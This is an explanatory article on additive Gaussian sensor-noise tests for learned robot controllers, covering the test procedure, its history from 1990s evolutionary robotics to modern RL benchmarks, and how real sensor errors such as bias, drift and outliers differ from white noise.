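# Sensor noise and learned robot controllers: how additive Gaussian noise tests work and what they show

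## What a sensor noise test is and why robots need one

A sensor noise test measures how much worse a trained robot controller performs its task when small random errors are added to the sensor readings it receives. Most of these controllers learned their task in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Real sensors are never exact, and a controller trained only on the exact readings that a simulator can supply may fail when its readings are slightly off.

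The Mini Pupper 2, a four-legged walking robot that costs about $300, shows how large sensor noise can be. A sensor in each of its twelve joints reports the joint's angle, and an inertial sensor in the body reports how the body turns and tilts. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) reports that the measured noise in the joint angles has a standard deviation of 0.101 radians, nearly six degrees. Joint speeds are noisier because the servos do not report them, so software has to subtract each angle from the next and divide by the 0.04 seconds in between. If the errors in the two angles are independent, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.101 radians, and dividing by 0.04 gives about 3.6 radians per second. Weddington and colleagues measured 3.17, or about half a turn per second, so a leg that is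 standing still can appear to swing that fast.

Suppose a controller was trained on exact simulator values. In the simulator, a high reading for leg speed always came from a fast-moving leg, and braking the leg was the right response. On a real robot, sensor noise may produce the same reading when the leg is at rest, and the controller brakes it anyway. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes the same problem in two-legged robots, where hardware can only estimate the joint angles, speeds and body positions that simulators supply exactly, and errors in those estimates disrupt the timing of the gait.

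### Policies, episodes and the closed loop

A robot's *policy*, or *learned controller*, is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. The *state* is the true condition of the robot and its surroundings, and the *observation* is the sensors' measurement of it. An *episode* is one complete run of a task, from reset to success, failure or a time limit, and the *return* is the total reward the robot collects in it. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. A training episode lasted 100 steps, or about four seconds. The reward for each step was 0 if the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. Ignoring the discount that learning algorithms usually apply to later rewards, an arm that gets the puck close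 enough after 40 steps and keeps it there has a return of −40.

A robot's sensor readings determine its actions, and its actions change the next readings. Because of this *closed loop*, measuring how much a wrong input changes a policy's output isn't enough to judge how well the policy tolerates noise. A false knee angle produces a wrong command, which moves the leg to the wrong place, and the next reading accurately reflects that displacement. The policy may then correct the error within a few steps, or successive errors may push the robot into a posture from which it cannot recover. *ECO* (2026) reports that sensor noise made a humanoid unstable at ground contact when its ankle controllers reacted strongly to errors in position and speed, and that softer ankle settings made it steadier. Finding out whether a given policy recovers requires running the whole loop.

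### How the test works

The tester first freezes the policy, so that its weights no longer change. At every time step *t* the tester then takes the observation *o*, which is a list of readings, and gives the policy this instead:

õₜ = oₜ + εₜ,  εₜ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here εₜ is a list of random numbers, one for each reading, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the *noise level*. The identity matrix I means that the errors in different readings are independent and equally large on average. The numbers are drawn anew at every step, so the error at one step is also independent of the error at the next, which makes this *white noise*. The robot runs many episodes, and the tester averages their returns to get J(σ). The test result is J(0) − J(σ), the noise-free average minus the noisy one.

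A test needs many episodes because two runs at the same σ can differ by chance. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, averaged 25 episodes for each score, all from the same starting state. They also ran a *noise sweep*, repeating the test at increasing values of σ, starting from zero, and plotting performance against noise.

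The test adds noise only to the readings the policy receives. The robot's true state doesn't change, and the reward must be computed from that state, or the score will be noisy too. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a public collection of more than sixty simulated tasks with optional disturbances, and the code in its *Observation Disruptor* documentation follows this rule. It rewards a simulated walker for the true forward speed of its torso and adds the random error only to the readings it returns. However, the code departs from the formula by drawing a single random number and adding it to every reading, so all the joints appear to shift by the same amount. Two tests with the same σ can therefore disturb a policy differently. For example, a policy that responds only to the difference between two joint angles is unaffected by this shared error, whereas independent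 errors would disturb that difference with a standard deviation of √2 σ.

σ carries the unit of the reading. Suppose a hip joint stands at 0.50 radians and σ is 0.1 radians, about what the Mini Pupper's sensors produce. Roughly two readings in three then fall between 0.40 and 0.60, and one in twenty or so falls outside the range from 0.30 to 0.70. Twelve joints at 25 readings a second make 300 readings, so about fourteen of them every second are off by more than 0.2 radians, or eleven degrees. Where the policy observes the position of an object, the natural unit is length. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), a study of a robot hand, σ was 1 centimetre along each axis during training and reached 3 centimetres in the tests.

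The same σ means different things for different kinds of readings. For joint speeds, a σ of 0.1 radians per second is a thirtieth of the noise on the Mini Pupper, so testers often give each kind of reading its own σ or rescale the readings first. This matters for a sweep that Weddington and colleagues used to decide which joint readings to keep. They compared the robot's gait under exact readings with its gait under noisy readings and its gait with all joint readings set to zero. At a σ near 0.2, the noisy readings became worse than none. The measured angle noise, 0.101 radians, was below that level, so the angles were still useful, but only just. The speed noise was far above it, so they stopped feeding measured speeds to the policy. The evidence for dropping the speeds is weaker than the evidence for keeping the angles, because the sweep appears to have used the same σ for angles, speeds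 and motor efforts, and the damage at 0.2 may have come mostly from the angles.

Adding noise also turns a fully observed task into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a task in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action, but the policy receives an observation that does not fully reveal the state. With noise, the same reading can come from many different states. At a σ of 0.1 radians, for example, a hip reading of 0.50 may come from a hip at 0.40 or at 0.60.

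In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) classed the noisy versions of their standard control problems as partially observable tasks, in which the controller has to infer the present state from past observations and actions. A frozen policy without memory cannot do this and responds to each reading as if it were exact. This is a large part of why a policy can perform very well in the clean simulator and poorly in the test.

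### Why the noise is Gaussian

The physical argument for Gaussian noise rests on the central limit theorem. The sum of many small, independent errors is approximately normal, almost regardless of how each error is distributed, as long as none dominates. A joint reading may collect such errors from electrical interference, rounding, play in the gears and the timing of the measurement. Their variances add, so independent errors with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.07 radians produce a total error with a standard deviation of about 0.1 radians. The argument covers only errors that vary randomly from one reading to the next, but the position estimates of real legged robots also drift and hold offsets, as *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) points out.

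Researchers probably use additive Gaussian noise more for convenience than for physical realism, because one number sets its severity. In the test suite of *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), a user switches the noise on by entering one standard deviation for observations and another for actions. *CMR* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, uses a single factor to scale the preset noise on all the robot's readings, with a moderate value of 1 for training and higher values for stress tests. This makes it easy to plot a curve across noise levels and to compare two policies at the same level.

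The test also needs only a line of code and some extra episodes for each noise level, and anyone who keeps the random seed can reproduce exactly the same errors. The tester has to intercept the sensor readings and score the robot but needs no access to the policy's internals, so the same procedure works on a small network, a network with memory, a hand-written controller or a policy that a company supplies as sealed software. Glossop and colleagues could put four learning methods through identical noise, including two designed for robustness.

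The Gaussian shape is not necessarily the correct one, however. Gu and colleagues offer uniform noise, which limits the size of each error, as another default. Gaussian noise has no such limit. Unless the tester clips the readings, a high σ will occasionally produce one no working sensor could give, such as a joint angle beyond the joint's mechanical stop.

### Noise that enters elsewhere

Randomness can enter the control loop at other points too, and a policy that copes with it at one point may fail at another. Glossop and colleagues tested three points separately on a standard problem, in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. *Observation noise* altered the policy's readings of the cart's position (in metres) and speed (metres per second) and the pole's angle (radians) and angular speed (radians per second). *Action noise* altered the force on the cart (newtons) after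 the policy had chosen it. Disturbances to the *dynamics*, the mechanics of the system itself, were taps on the top of the pole. In other studies, a change in dynamics means heavier limbs or a more slippery floor.

Observation noise affects the motors only through the policy, so errors in a reading have no effect if the policy ignores that reading. Action noise affects the motors whatever the policy does. When the dynamics change, the reading and the command are both still correct, but the command has a different effect. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) express this distinction in terms of probabilities in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. A change in sensor noise alters p(o | s), the probability of an observation given the state, while a change in dynamics alters p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state given the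 current state and action. They want every claim of robustness to name the part that changed. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in the observations.

*Training noise* follows the same formula as the test noise but is added while the policy is still learning. *PGTT* (2025), for example, adds Gaussian noise to every reading of a walking robot during training, along with random changes in limb masses, motor gains and friction. Training noise is meant to make a policy tolerate errors, whereas the test measures how much error a finished policy can tolerate. Readers need to know both noise levels to interpret a test result, because if a policy trained with errors of 1 centimetre, passing a test at 1 centimetre shows only that it can handle errors like those in its training.

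Adding sensor noise during training can greatly improve a policy's performance on a real robot. Peng and colleagues added noise to each reading with a standard deviation of 5% of that reading's usual spread. The resulting policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm, compared with 25% of 12 trials for a policy trained without the noise. Even with only 12 trials for the second policy, the gap is too wide to attribute to chance, but the noise may also have prepared the first policy for simulator flaws other than missing sensor error.

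A learning algorithm adds *exploration noise* to the robot's actions so that the robot tries movements the policy would not otherwise choose. For the puck-pushing arm, this noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 radians. It is normally turned off after training. If the tester leaves it on, or lets a policy keep choosing its actions partly at random, that randomness has already lowered J(0), the return without sensor noise, and the policy can look more tolerant of sensor noise than it is.

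## How noise tests entered robot learning, 1990 to 2025

The first researchers to study noise in learned controllers worried that a controller trained in simulation could come to depend on regularities that real robots lack, such as identical sensor readings every time the robot stands in the same place. From about 1990, a few groups deliberately varied the noise and recorded how well the learned controllers performed, mostly to find out how much noise a training simulator should contain. They also measured how much noise a finished controller can tolerate, but this became a separate test only later.

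### A plane, a missile and noisy instruments

Ramsey, Grefenstette and Schultz (1990), in *Simulation-Assisted Learning by Competition*, studied what happens when the training simulation has more or less noise than the environment where the controller must work. Schultz and Grefenstette (1992), in *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles*, summarized the finding that if the simulation is noisier and more varied than the real world, what a controller learns there is robust and might carry over.

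The same three researchers, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz of the US Naval Research Laboratory, described an experiment on this question in a longer paper, *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (1990). They simulated a plane that has to evade a missile. The missile starts out faster than the plane but loses speed as it manoeuvres, and falls from the sky if it becomes too slow. Four of the controller's six readings describe the missile: its distance, its speed, the direction in which it lies and the direction in which it is heading. The other two are the plane's turning rate and a clock. At each step the controller chooses one of nine turning rates. It earns 1,000 points for an escape, but only ten points for each second survived if the missile hits.

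The controller was a "plan", a list of at most 32 if-then rules. To improve it, a *genetic algorithm* kept a population of 100 plans and scored each one by trying it out. It then formed the next generation by recombining the better plans and making random changes to them.

Grefenstette and colleagues ran the task in two versions of the simulator. One gave the controller readings that were exact apart from rounding. The other added a Gaussian error to each of the four missile readings, with a standard deviation of 10% of that sensor's range, or 36 degrees for the missile's heading. In their example, a true heading of 66 degrees and a random error of 22 degrees give 88, which the sensor rounds to 90.

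They then tested the plans from each version in both versions. Every ten generations, they ran the best current plan for 100 episodes in the test version, and they repeated the whole procedure 20 times with different random seeds. Plans learned with exact readings did poorly when the readings were noisy, but plans learned with noisy readings lost no significant performance when the readings were exact.

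A companion experiment on starting conditions suggests why. If the missile always starts at the same distance and speed, a plan can succeed by timing alone, for example by waiting three steps and then turning hard right, but that plan fails against a missile that arrives faster or slower. Exact sensor readings are a similar regularity, and rules that depend on them fail when the readings vary. Varied starting conditions produced plans that worked in a much wider range of situations, but the algorithm learned them more slowly, and they did slightly worse on the fixed starting conditions than plans trained only on those conditions.

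The experiment used only one noise level besides zero, and its target was another simulator. It therefore could not show what happens when a simulator has more noise than a real robot, such as twice as much. But one of its four combinations, training with exact readings and testing with noisy ones, is nearly the same test that robot researchers run today.

Schultz and Grefenstette, of the Navy group, simulated an underwater vehicle that had to cross a minefield using sonar. They added Gaussian noise to the distance readings and also gave the sonar a small chance of missing an object or reporting one that was not there.

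### The Khepera experiments

Evolutionary robotics uses genetic algorithms to design robot controllers, usually neural networks. Evaluating thousands of candidates on hardware takes too long, so the field needed simulators, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned that programs that work well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of the University of Sussex tested how far the right amount of simulated noise could prevent this, in a comparison that ended with tests on a real robot.

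Their robot was the Khepera, a cylinder 5.8 centimetres across with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors that can detect nearby objects or measure ambient light. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, including how much the values fluctuated, and fitted equations to the measurements. They could then run the simulator with no noise, or with roughly Gaussian noise at either the measured standard deviation or twice that. The noise affected the motors as well as the sensors, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of sensor noise.

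For each noise level, they evolved controllers for two behaviours. One was to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimetre square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. The other was to approach a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena. Each evolutionary run started from 64 random networks and made 1,000 evaluations, each with two trials of 20 simulated seconds. They did five runs for each combination of behaviour and noise level, thirty in all.

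Jakobi and colleagues then loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera and gave each one two marks out of ten. One mark was for how well it performed in simulation, and the other for how closely its real behaviour corresponded to its simulated behaviour. The averages were:

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance: correspondence | Obstacle avoidance: quality | Light seeking: correspondence | Light seeking: quality |
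|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The measured noise level had the best average in every column, but each average covers five controllers, and the individual scores overlap. For obstacle avoidance, controllers from the noise-free simulator scored between 4 and 8 for correspondence, and those from the simulator with measured noise scored between 7 and 9. Pooling the two behaviours gives ten controllers per noise level, with an average of 7.9 for measured noise and 5.9 and 6.1 for the other two levels. The standard deviation within each group is about 1.5 points, so chance alone would seldom produce gaps of nearly two points.

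Bias in the marking is a more serious worry. The researchers awarded the marks themselves, by eye, and do not report hiding from the markers which noise level each controller came from. They thought an objective score might be possible but could not describe one.

Their accounts of individual controllers are better evidence than the averages because they explain how the failures happened. One obstacle avoider from the noise-free simulator turned exactly ninety degrees every time. In simulation, this kept the robot going round the arena indefinitely and earned a high fitness score. The real Khepera never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it could not settle into this circuit. The network was also blind on one side, and the robot ended up hitting objects.

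A light seeker from the simulator with doubled noise failed in the opposite way. It used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were only just lit. The network sorted its inputs into bands, and at this brightness both readings tended to stay in the lowest band, which produced no forward drive. In simulation, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings into a higher band together, and the robot moved forward. This rarely happened on the real robot, which had half as much noise. It jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The light seeker scored 7 for behaviour in simulation and 2 for correspondence.

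This light seeker performed worse with less noise, so the loss defined earlier, J(0) − J(σ), would be negative. A tester who ran it only at its training noise level would see nearly ideal behaviour and have no reason to suspect that it depended on the noise. Cases like this are a reason to include zero noise and other levels below the training level in a sweep.

Noise also affected which controllers evolved. Without it, the genetic algorithm tended to produce brittle strategies that did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. With doubled noise, the same network could get very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations, which made it harder for the algorithm to select the better networks. Each evaluation had only two trials, and Jakobi and colleagues note that more trials would have made the scores more reliable but the runs longer. They also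 thought it was a coincidence that the same noise level produced both the best behaviour and the best transfer.

### Adding more noise than the robot has

Husbands and Harvey had earlier suggested using more noise than the real robot has, which they called an *envelope of noise*. Every simulator contains errors its builders do not know about, and extra noise might mask them, so that a controller able to cope with the noise could also cope with the errors. Jakobi and colleagues described their support for the idea as inconclusive. It came from the fact that their simulator produced controllers that transferred well even though it ignored differences between individual sensors and the detailed shape of each sensor's noise. Doubling the noise tested the idea more directly, and the doubled noise did worse than the measured noise on both behaviours.

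*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) turned the suggestion into a method for building simulators. Jakobi argued that most of a simulator need not be accurate, in reply to critics who had said that an accurate simulator of a complicated robot would take too long to build and run to save any time. The designer chooses a small set of interactions between robot and surroundings that are sufficient for the task, models those reasonably well, and changes everything else at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on the randomly changed parts will succeed in some trials and fail in others. Only controllers that rely on the chosen interactions score well every time, so the genetic algorithm should select them.

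In one of Jakobi's examples, a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The designer knows the range but not how the real values are distributed within it. A simulator that always returned 7 could lead controllers to depend on that value. If the simulator instead changes how it picks values from trial to trial, controllers can depend only on the range. This noise varies between trials, unlike the white noise of a standard test, and it affects whole features of the simulated world as well as sensor readings. The approach closely resembles what robot researchers now call *domain randomization*, which means varying a simulator's properties during training.

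Jakobi applied the method to two robots. A Khepera performed a simple memory task, and a camera-equipped robot at Sussex that hung from a gantry learned to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. Controllers that had scored reliably in simulation were extremely robust in reality, even though the gantry robot worked in very noisy conditions. Jakobi also dropped the 1995 study's criterion that the real robot should behave as the simulated one did, and counted a transfer as successful if the real robot did its task. Noise tests generally apply the same standard when they score return or success rate, since a controller may move very differently under noise and still complete the task.

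The method requires the designer to know in advance what the controller needs. Meeden (1998) pointed out in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* that a controller evolved this way is less likely to discover useful features of the world that the designer did not expect to matter.

In *Noise and the pursuit of complexity* (1998), Seth evolved a simulated Khepera to navigate back to a home position and found that high noise levels led to more complex behaviour and could speed up evolution. By contrast, doubled noise had caused trouble in the 1995 experiments, and Grefenstette and colleagues had seen slower learning under varied starting conditions. The tasks and algorithms differed, so there is probably no general rule about whether noise speeds up or slows down learning. Seth's controllers evolved in a simulator, so the result is also little evidence of how they would have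 worked on a real robot.

By then a rule of thumb had formed, which Meeden presented as a summary of earlier work, including the 1995 Khepera study. The rule was to match the real noise if possible, and otherwise to use too much rather than too little. The missile experiment supports this advice, but the Khepera results only partly support it. For obstacle avoidance, doubled noise led to slightly better transfer than no noise (6.8 against 6.2). For light seeking, it led to slightly worse transfer (5.4 against 5.6), but that difference depends on the one jittering controller, without which the other four average 6.25.

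Meeden tested whether simulated noise should be correlated between sensors. With a bulb two feet away, the fluctuations of two neighbouring light sensors were 85% correlated, but simulators usually gave each sensor an independent error. Meeden therefore built a simulator in which all the light sensors shared part of their error, and evolved controllers to keep a Khepera robot facing a light, with ten runs using partly shared noise and ten using independent noise. When the controllers first moved to the real robot, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. After further evolution on the robot, the controllers that had started with partly shared noise averaged 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.763 for those that had started with independent noise. This small but significant difference appeared when the overall noise was 5%. At 10%, the two groups performed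 similarly.

### Noise becomes a benchmark setting

In the 2010s, researchers training large neural networks with reinforcement learning began comparing algorithms on standard collections of simulated tasks. They added sensor noise to these benchmarks as an optional difficulty. Duan and colleagues' benchmark had 31 tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. For this and the other basic tasks, they included a version with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) on the observations. This version also delayed every action by three time steps, or 0.15 seconds on the cart task. Because noise and delay always came together, readers cannot determine the effect of noise alone from the scores.

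Using a σ of 0.1 for every reading also makes the noise severe for some readings and mild for others. In the balancing task, an episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. One standard deviation of noise is therefore half the permitted tilt but only a twenty-fourth of the permitted travel.

Duan and colleagues trained the algorithms with noise and delay from the start and scored each one by its average return over all of training. A low score could therefore mean that the algorithm learned slowly or that its final policy was poor. The score does not measure how well a policy trained on exact readings performs when noise is added afterward.

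Comparing the noisy scores with the clean ones is also misleading because the episodes had different length limits. In pole balancing, clean episodes lasted up to 500 steps and noisy ones up to 100. A step earns at most 10 points, so the maximum scores were 5,000 and 1,000. One algorithm, truncated natural policy gradient (TNPG), averaged 3,986 on the clean task and 916 on the noisy one, or about 80% and 92% of the maximum. The higher percentage does not show that noise helped, because TNPG trained a network with memory on the noisy task and one without memory on the clean task, and a shorter episode leaves less time for the pole to fall.

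A fairer comparison is with another variant of the task, which had the same episode length and type of network but used exact readings and withheld all speeds. TNPG averaged 945 without speed readings and 916 with noise and delay. A related algorithm, trust region policy optimization, fell from 960 to 606. Relative entropy policy search fell from 898 to 100, which is about what random actions earn. Because the losses differed so much between algorithms, these scores are better evidence about learning algorithms than about the difficulty of balancing a pole with noisy sensors.

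Four years later, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* tested Gaussian observation noise, Gaussian action noise and delays one at a time. Its team, from Google Research and DeepMind, used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They ran two learning algorithms for 30,000 episodes on each task, with five random seeds. Performance fell as action delays grew, so the three-step delay probably caused part of the losses in the earlier benchmark by Duan and colleagues, although the cart and walker tasks in that benchmark were different.

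The team also simulated two faults that Gaussian noise does not represent. A *stuck* sensor keeps reporting its last value for a number of steps, and a *dropped* sensor sends a default value instead of a measurement. They varied how often the faults occurred and how long they lasted, and found that both kinds significantly reduced final performance. The paper plots the Gaussian results without stating a finding, so it gives no simple ranking of the three problems.

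In a further experiment, they left the real readings unchanged and added extra readings of pure Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both algorithms still reached the best performance on three of the four tasks, the exception being the humanoid, although they learned the walker task a little more slowly. An algorithm can apparently learn to ignore a reading that never carries information. Noise on a joint angle is a harder problem because the policy needs that reading.

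All of these agents also learned with the disturbance present. Each score is the average of the last 100 training episodes, which makes it a closer measure of the finished policy than Duan and colleagues' average over all of training. The team ran no separate test phase because, in their view, a real system has no separate training and evaluation environments and the agent has to learn while it works. They made an exception for changes in the robot's body and surroundings, where they took policies trained in the unmodified simulator and altered properties such as the length of the pole or the friction of the ground. In many cases the policies failed completely. The team did not report the same test with sensor noise.

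### From learning under noise to testing finished policies

The 2020 design, which lets the agent learn under noise, suits robots that keep learning in service, because they will meet sensor noise while they learn. Many robot controllers, like the puck-pushing arm of Peng and colleagues, instead learn in a simulator and then run on hardware with their weights fixed, so the frozen-policy test is more relevant to how they are used.

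The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same algorithm. An agent that trains under noise can adapt to it, for example by moving more cautiously or by relying on its less noisy readings. Training on exact readings does not encourage these adaptations, and a frozen policy cannot learn them during the test. An algorithm may therefore learn well at σ = 0.1 but produce a policy that fails at the same σ if it trains on clean readings.

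Freezing the policy also makes the effect of noise easier to isolate. The network, episode length and scoring method are the same at every noise level, so any fall in return beyond chance variation must come from the noise. Readers cannot draw that conclusion from the tables of Duan and colleagues. Glossop and colleagues used frozen policies in their 2022 noise sweeps.

The 1990 question of which direction of mismatch does harm has also resurfaced. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) varied the noise between training and testing and reported unexpected gains from a mismatch. They added the noise to the dynamics, not the sensors, so their result does not overturn the missile experiment, but it does cast doubt on the general belief that training conditions should always match test conditions.

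In 2025 Gu, Shi and colleagues tried to standardize robustness testing with Robust Gymnasium. Its shared code makes it easier for different research groups to add the same noise in the same way.

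## How real sensor errors differ from Gaussian noise

Real sensor errors seldom consist only of white noise with a constant σ, which is what the standard test adds. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes real sensor noise as often non-Gaussian, correlated over time and dependent on the state of the robot and its surroundings, but notes that many simulators use Gaussian noise of a fixed size.

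A fuller model of a reading yₜ has two more error terms:

yₜ = xₜ + b + dₜ + εₜ

reading = true value + episode bias + drift + white noise

The *bias* b stays the same for a whole episode, for example because someone mounted the camera slightly crooked. The *drift* dₜ starts at zero and changes slowly, for example as the sensor warms up. The standard test adds only the white noise εₜ and leaves b and dₜ at zero.

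Some errors don't fit this sum. Rounding error depends on the true value, and the error from a delay depends on how fast that value changes. Outliers are rare, very large errors. In a dropout, no new measurement arrives, as with the stuck and dropped sensors in the 2020 benchmark.

White noise is the easiest of these errors to remove. Suppose a camera measures the position of a stationary block 25 times, with a bias of 1 cm and white noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1 cm. Averaging n readings with independent noise reduces its standard deviation to σ/√n, which here is 1/√25 = 0.2 cm. The bias is the same in every reading, so it stays at 1 cm. The root-mean-square error falls only from 1.41 cm to 1.02 cm, and more readings cannot bring it below 1 cm.

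### Inertial sensors and the Allan deviation

The 2017 tutorial *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* gives measurements from the inertial sensors in a smartphone lying still on a table. Over ten seconds, the noise looked close to Gaussian but was not centred on zero. One axis of the gyroscope, which measures turning rate, had a bias of 0.0056 radians per second. Software that added up the turning rates to track the phone's orientation, without correcting for this bias, would be wrong by 19 degrees after one minute. By the end of a 55-minute recording, the bias on that axis had changed by about 0.0003 radians per second. Even if the software had subtracted the initial bias, its error would by then be growing by about one degree per minute.

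Engineers separate white noise from drift with the *Allan deviation*. They record a sensor at rest for hours, cut the recording into blocks of length τ, average the readings in each block, and compare each average ȳₖ with the next:

σ_A(τ) = √( ½ × mean of (ȳₖ₊₁ − ȳₖ)² )

The Allan deviation measures how much the average reading of a stationary sensor changes from one block of time to the next. It is plotted against the block length τ on logarithmic axes. If the sensor has only white noise, longer blocks average more of it away, and the curve falls as 1/√τ, with a slope of −1/2. If the bias wanders at random, it has more time to change between longer blocks, and the curve rises as √τ, with a slope of +1/2. *Noise modeling and analysis of an IMU-based attitude sensor* (2016) gives a slope of +1 for a bias that grows steadily. A constant bias does not appear in the plot because it cancels when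 one block's average is subtracted from the next.

*The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2018) applies the method to a Bosch BMI160 inertial chip that lay still for 111 hours. The gyroscope's white noise coefficient σ_w was 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ rad/s/√Hz, lower than the manufacturer's typical value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The coefficient σ_b for its wandering bias was 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ rad/s²/√Hz. The two fitted lines, σ_w/√τ and σ_b√(τ/3), cross at τ = √3 σ_w/σ_b, or about 63 seconds, so white noise dominates averages over a few seconds and drift dominates averages over many minutes. The drift part of the curve did not have a slope of exactly +1/2, possibly because of temperature changes, so the crossing point is only a rough guide.

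Many test episodes last ten to thirty seconds, which is too short for this gyroscope to drift much. Drift that has built up since the last calibration acts as a constant bias during the episode. Leaving bias out of a short test is therefore probably more serious than leaving out drift, though drift matters more for a robot that works for hours without recalibration.

A simulator can also have too much white noise and too little drift. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (Grimaldi, Di Maria and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in the underwater robot simulator Stonefish by comparing its inertial sensor with more than nine hours of data from a real one. The paper's replacement sensor model has about a third as much white noise in the gyroscope and a bias that drifts, and its Allan curve is much closer to the real sensor's. The model also includes scale errors, misaligned axes, time-correlated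 noise, rounding, temperature effects and thruster vibration.

They made a similar change to the simulated Doppler velocity log, a sonar that measures speed over the seabed, by adding a slowly changing bias to its white noise. With the vehicle stationary for three hours, both versions had short-term noise of about 0.02 metres per second, so a brief recording would hardly distinguish them. But the position calculated from the speeds drifted by 0.21 metres per hour with white noise alone and by 0.56 with the bias added. Both sensors were simulated, so the figures show the effect of the error model, not the accuracy of a real instrument.

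Real sensor errors can also have a non-Gaussian distribution. Hanani and Kipnis (2026), in *Robust Extended Kalman Filter for Land Navigation*, analysed the errors of roughly 150 low-cost gyroscopes and found many more large errors than a normal distribution would produce. They list vibration, electrical interference and readings beyond the sensor's range among the causes. In Gaussian noise, an error of more than four standard deviations occurs about once in 16,000 readings, so a standard test contains very few errors that large.

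The 2017 tutorial warns that an Allan deviation plot describes a sensor at rest in stable conditions, and that fast motion adds further errors. When *The TUM VI Benchmark* evaluated motion-tracking software, it used noise values larger than those from the Allan plot to allow for vibration and other effects missing from the model. A walking robot probably needs a similar allowance, because its body shakes at every footfall.

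### Joint encoders

The Mini Pupper's joint noise of 0.101 radians comes from very cheap hardware. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with much smaller errors and a different mix of them. The encoder bias was up to 0.015 radians in either direction, while the random noise in each joint angle was at most 0.0001 radians, 150 times less. These are training settings, not measurements. If they are roughly right, a sweep of white noise up to 0.1 radians would subject the G1 to random errors far larger than its encoders produce, and would still omit the bias, which is their main error.

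Rounding can act as either noise or bias. An encoder with 4,096 steps per turn reports angles in steps of 0.0015 radians. While the joint moves, the rounding error changes from reading to reading. When the joint stands still, the error stays the same, so averaging cannot remove it. Rounding also affects speeds calculated from angles. With readings 0.02 seconds apart, a one-step difference changes the calculated speed by 0.077 radians per second.

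A delay causes errors that depend on the motion, a pattern that zero-mean noise doesn't reproduce. The inertial readings in *The TUM VI Benchmark* arrived 5.3 milliseconds late. If a joint reading were equally late, a leg swinging at 5 radians per second would move 0.027 radians before the reading arrived. The reported angle would lag behind the true one throughout the swing, and the error would change sign when the leg swung back.

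### Cameras and object pose estimators

A stereo depth camera calculates distance from *disparity*, the shift in a point's position between two images taken side by side. For a point at distance z, a disparity error ε_d produces a distance error of

ε_z = ε_d z² / (fB)

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the two lenses. This follows from a formula in *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017). Doubling the distance quadruples the error, so a test with a single σ for all distances will be too harsh close to the camera or too lenient far from it. *MRFMap* (2020) also models a bias that changes with distance.

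A sensor's bias can be larger than its noise. *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025) reports that an Intel RealSense D435 had a standard deviation of 0.75% (1.5 cm) and a bias of 1.87% (3.7 cm) at 2 metres. The camera met the manufacturer's specification of better than 2% accuracy at this distance. A tester who set σ to 1.5 cm would have matched the noise but missed the larger bias.

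Depth cameras also drift. In *Characterisation of the Intel RealSense D415 Stereo Depth Camera* (2024), a motionless object appeared to move by up to 1.5 mm and rotate by up to 0.5 degrees while the camera warmed up. The readings settled after 10 to 20 minutes.

The noise in a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance by timing reflected light, depends on how much light returns. *Reliable iToF Depth Sensing via Sensor-Intrinsic Uncertainty Modeling and State-Space Restoration* (2026) compares noise measured over 100 repeated captures with a Gaussian model whose σ increases with distance but is the same across the image. The model deviates systematically from the measurements because it does not account for differences in the strength of the returning light. Real depth images also have gaps, often along the edges of objects.

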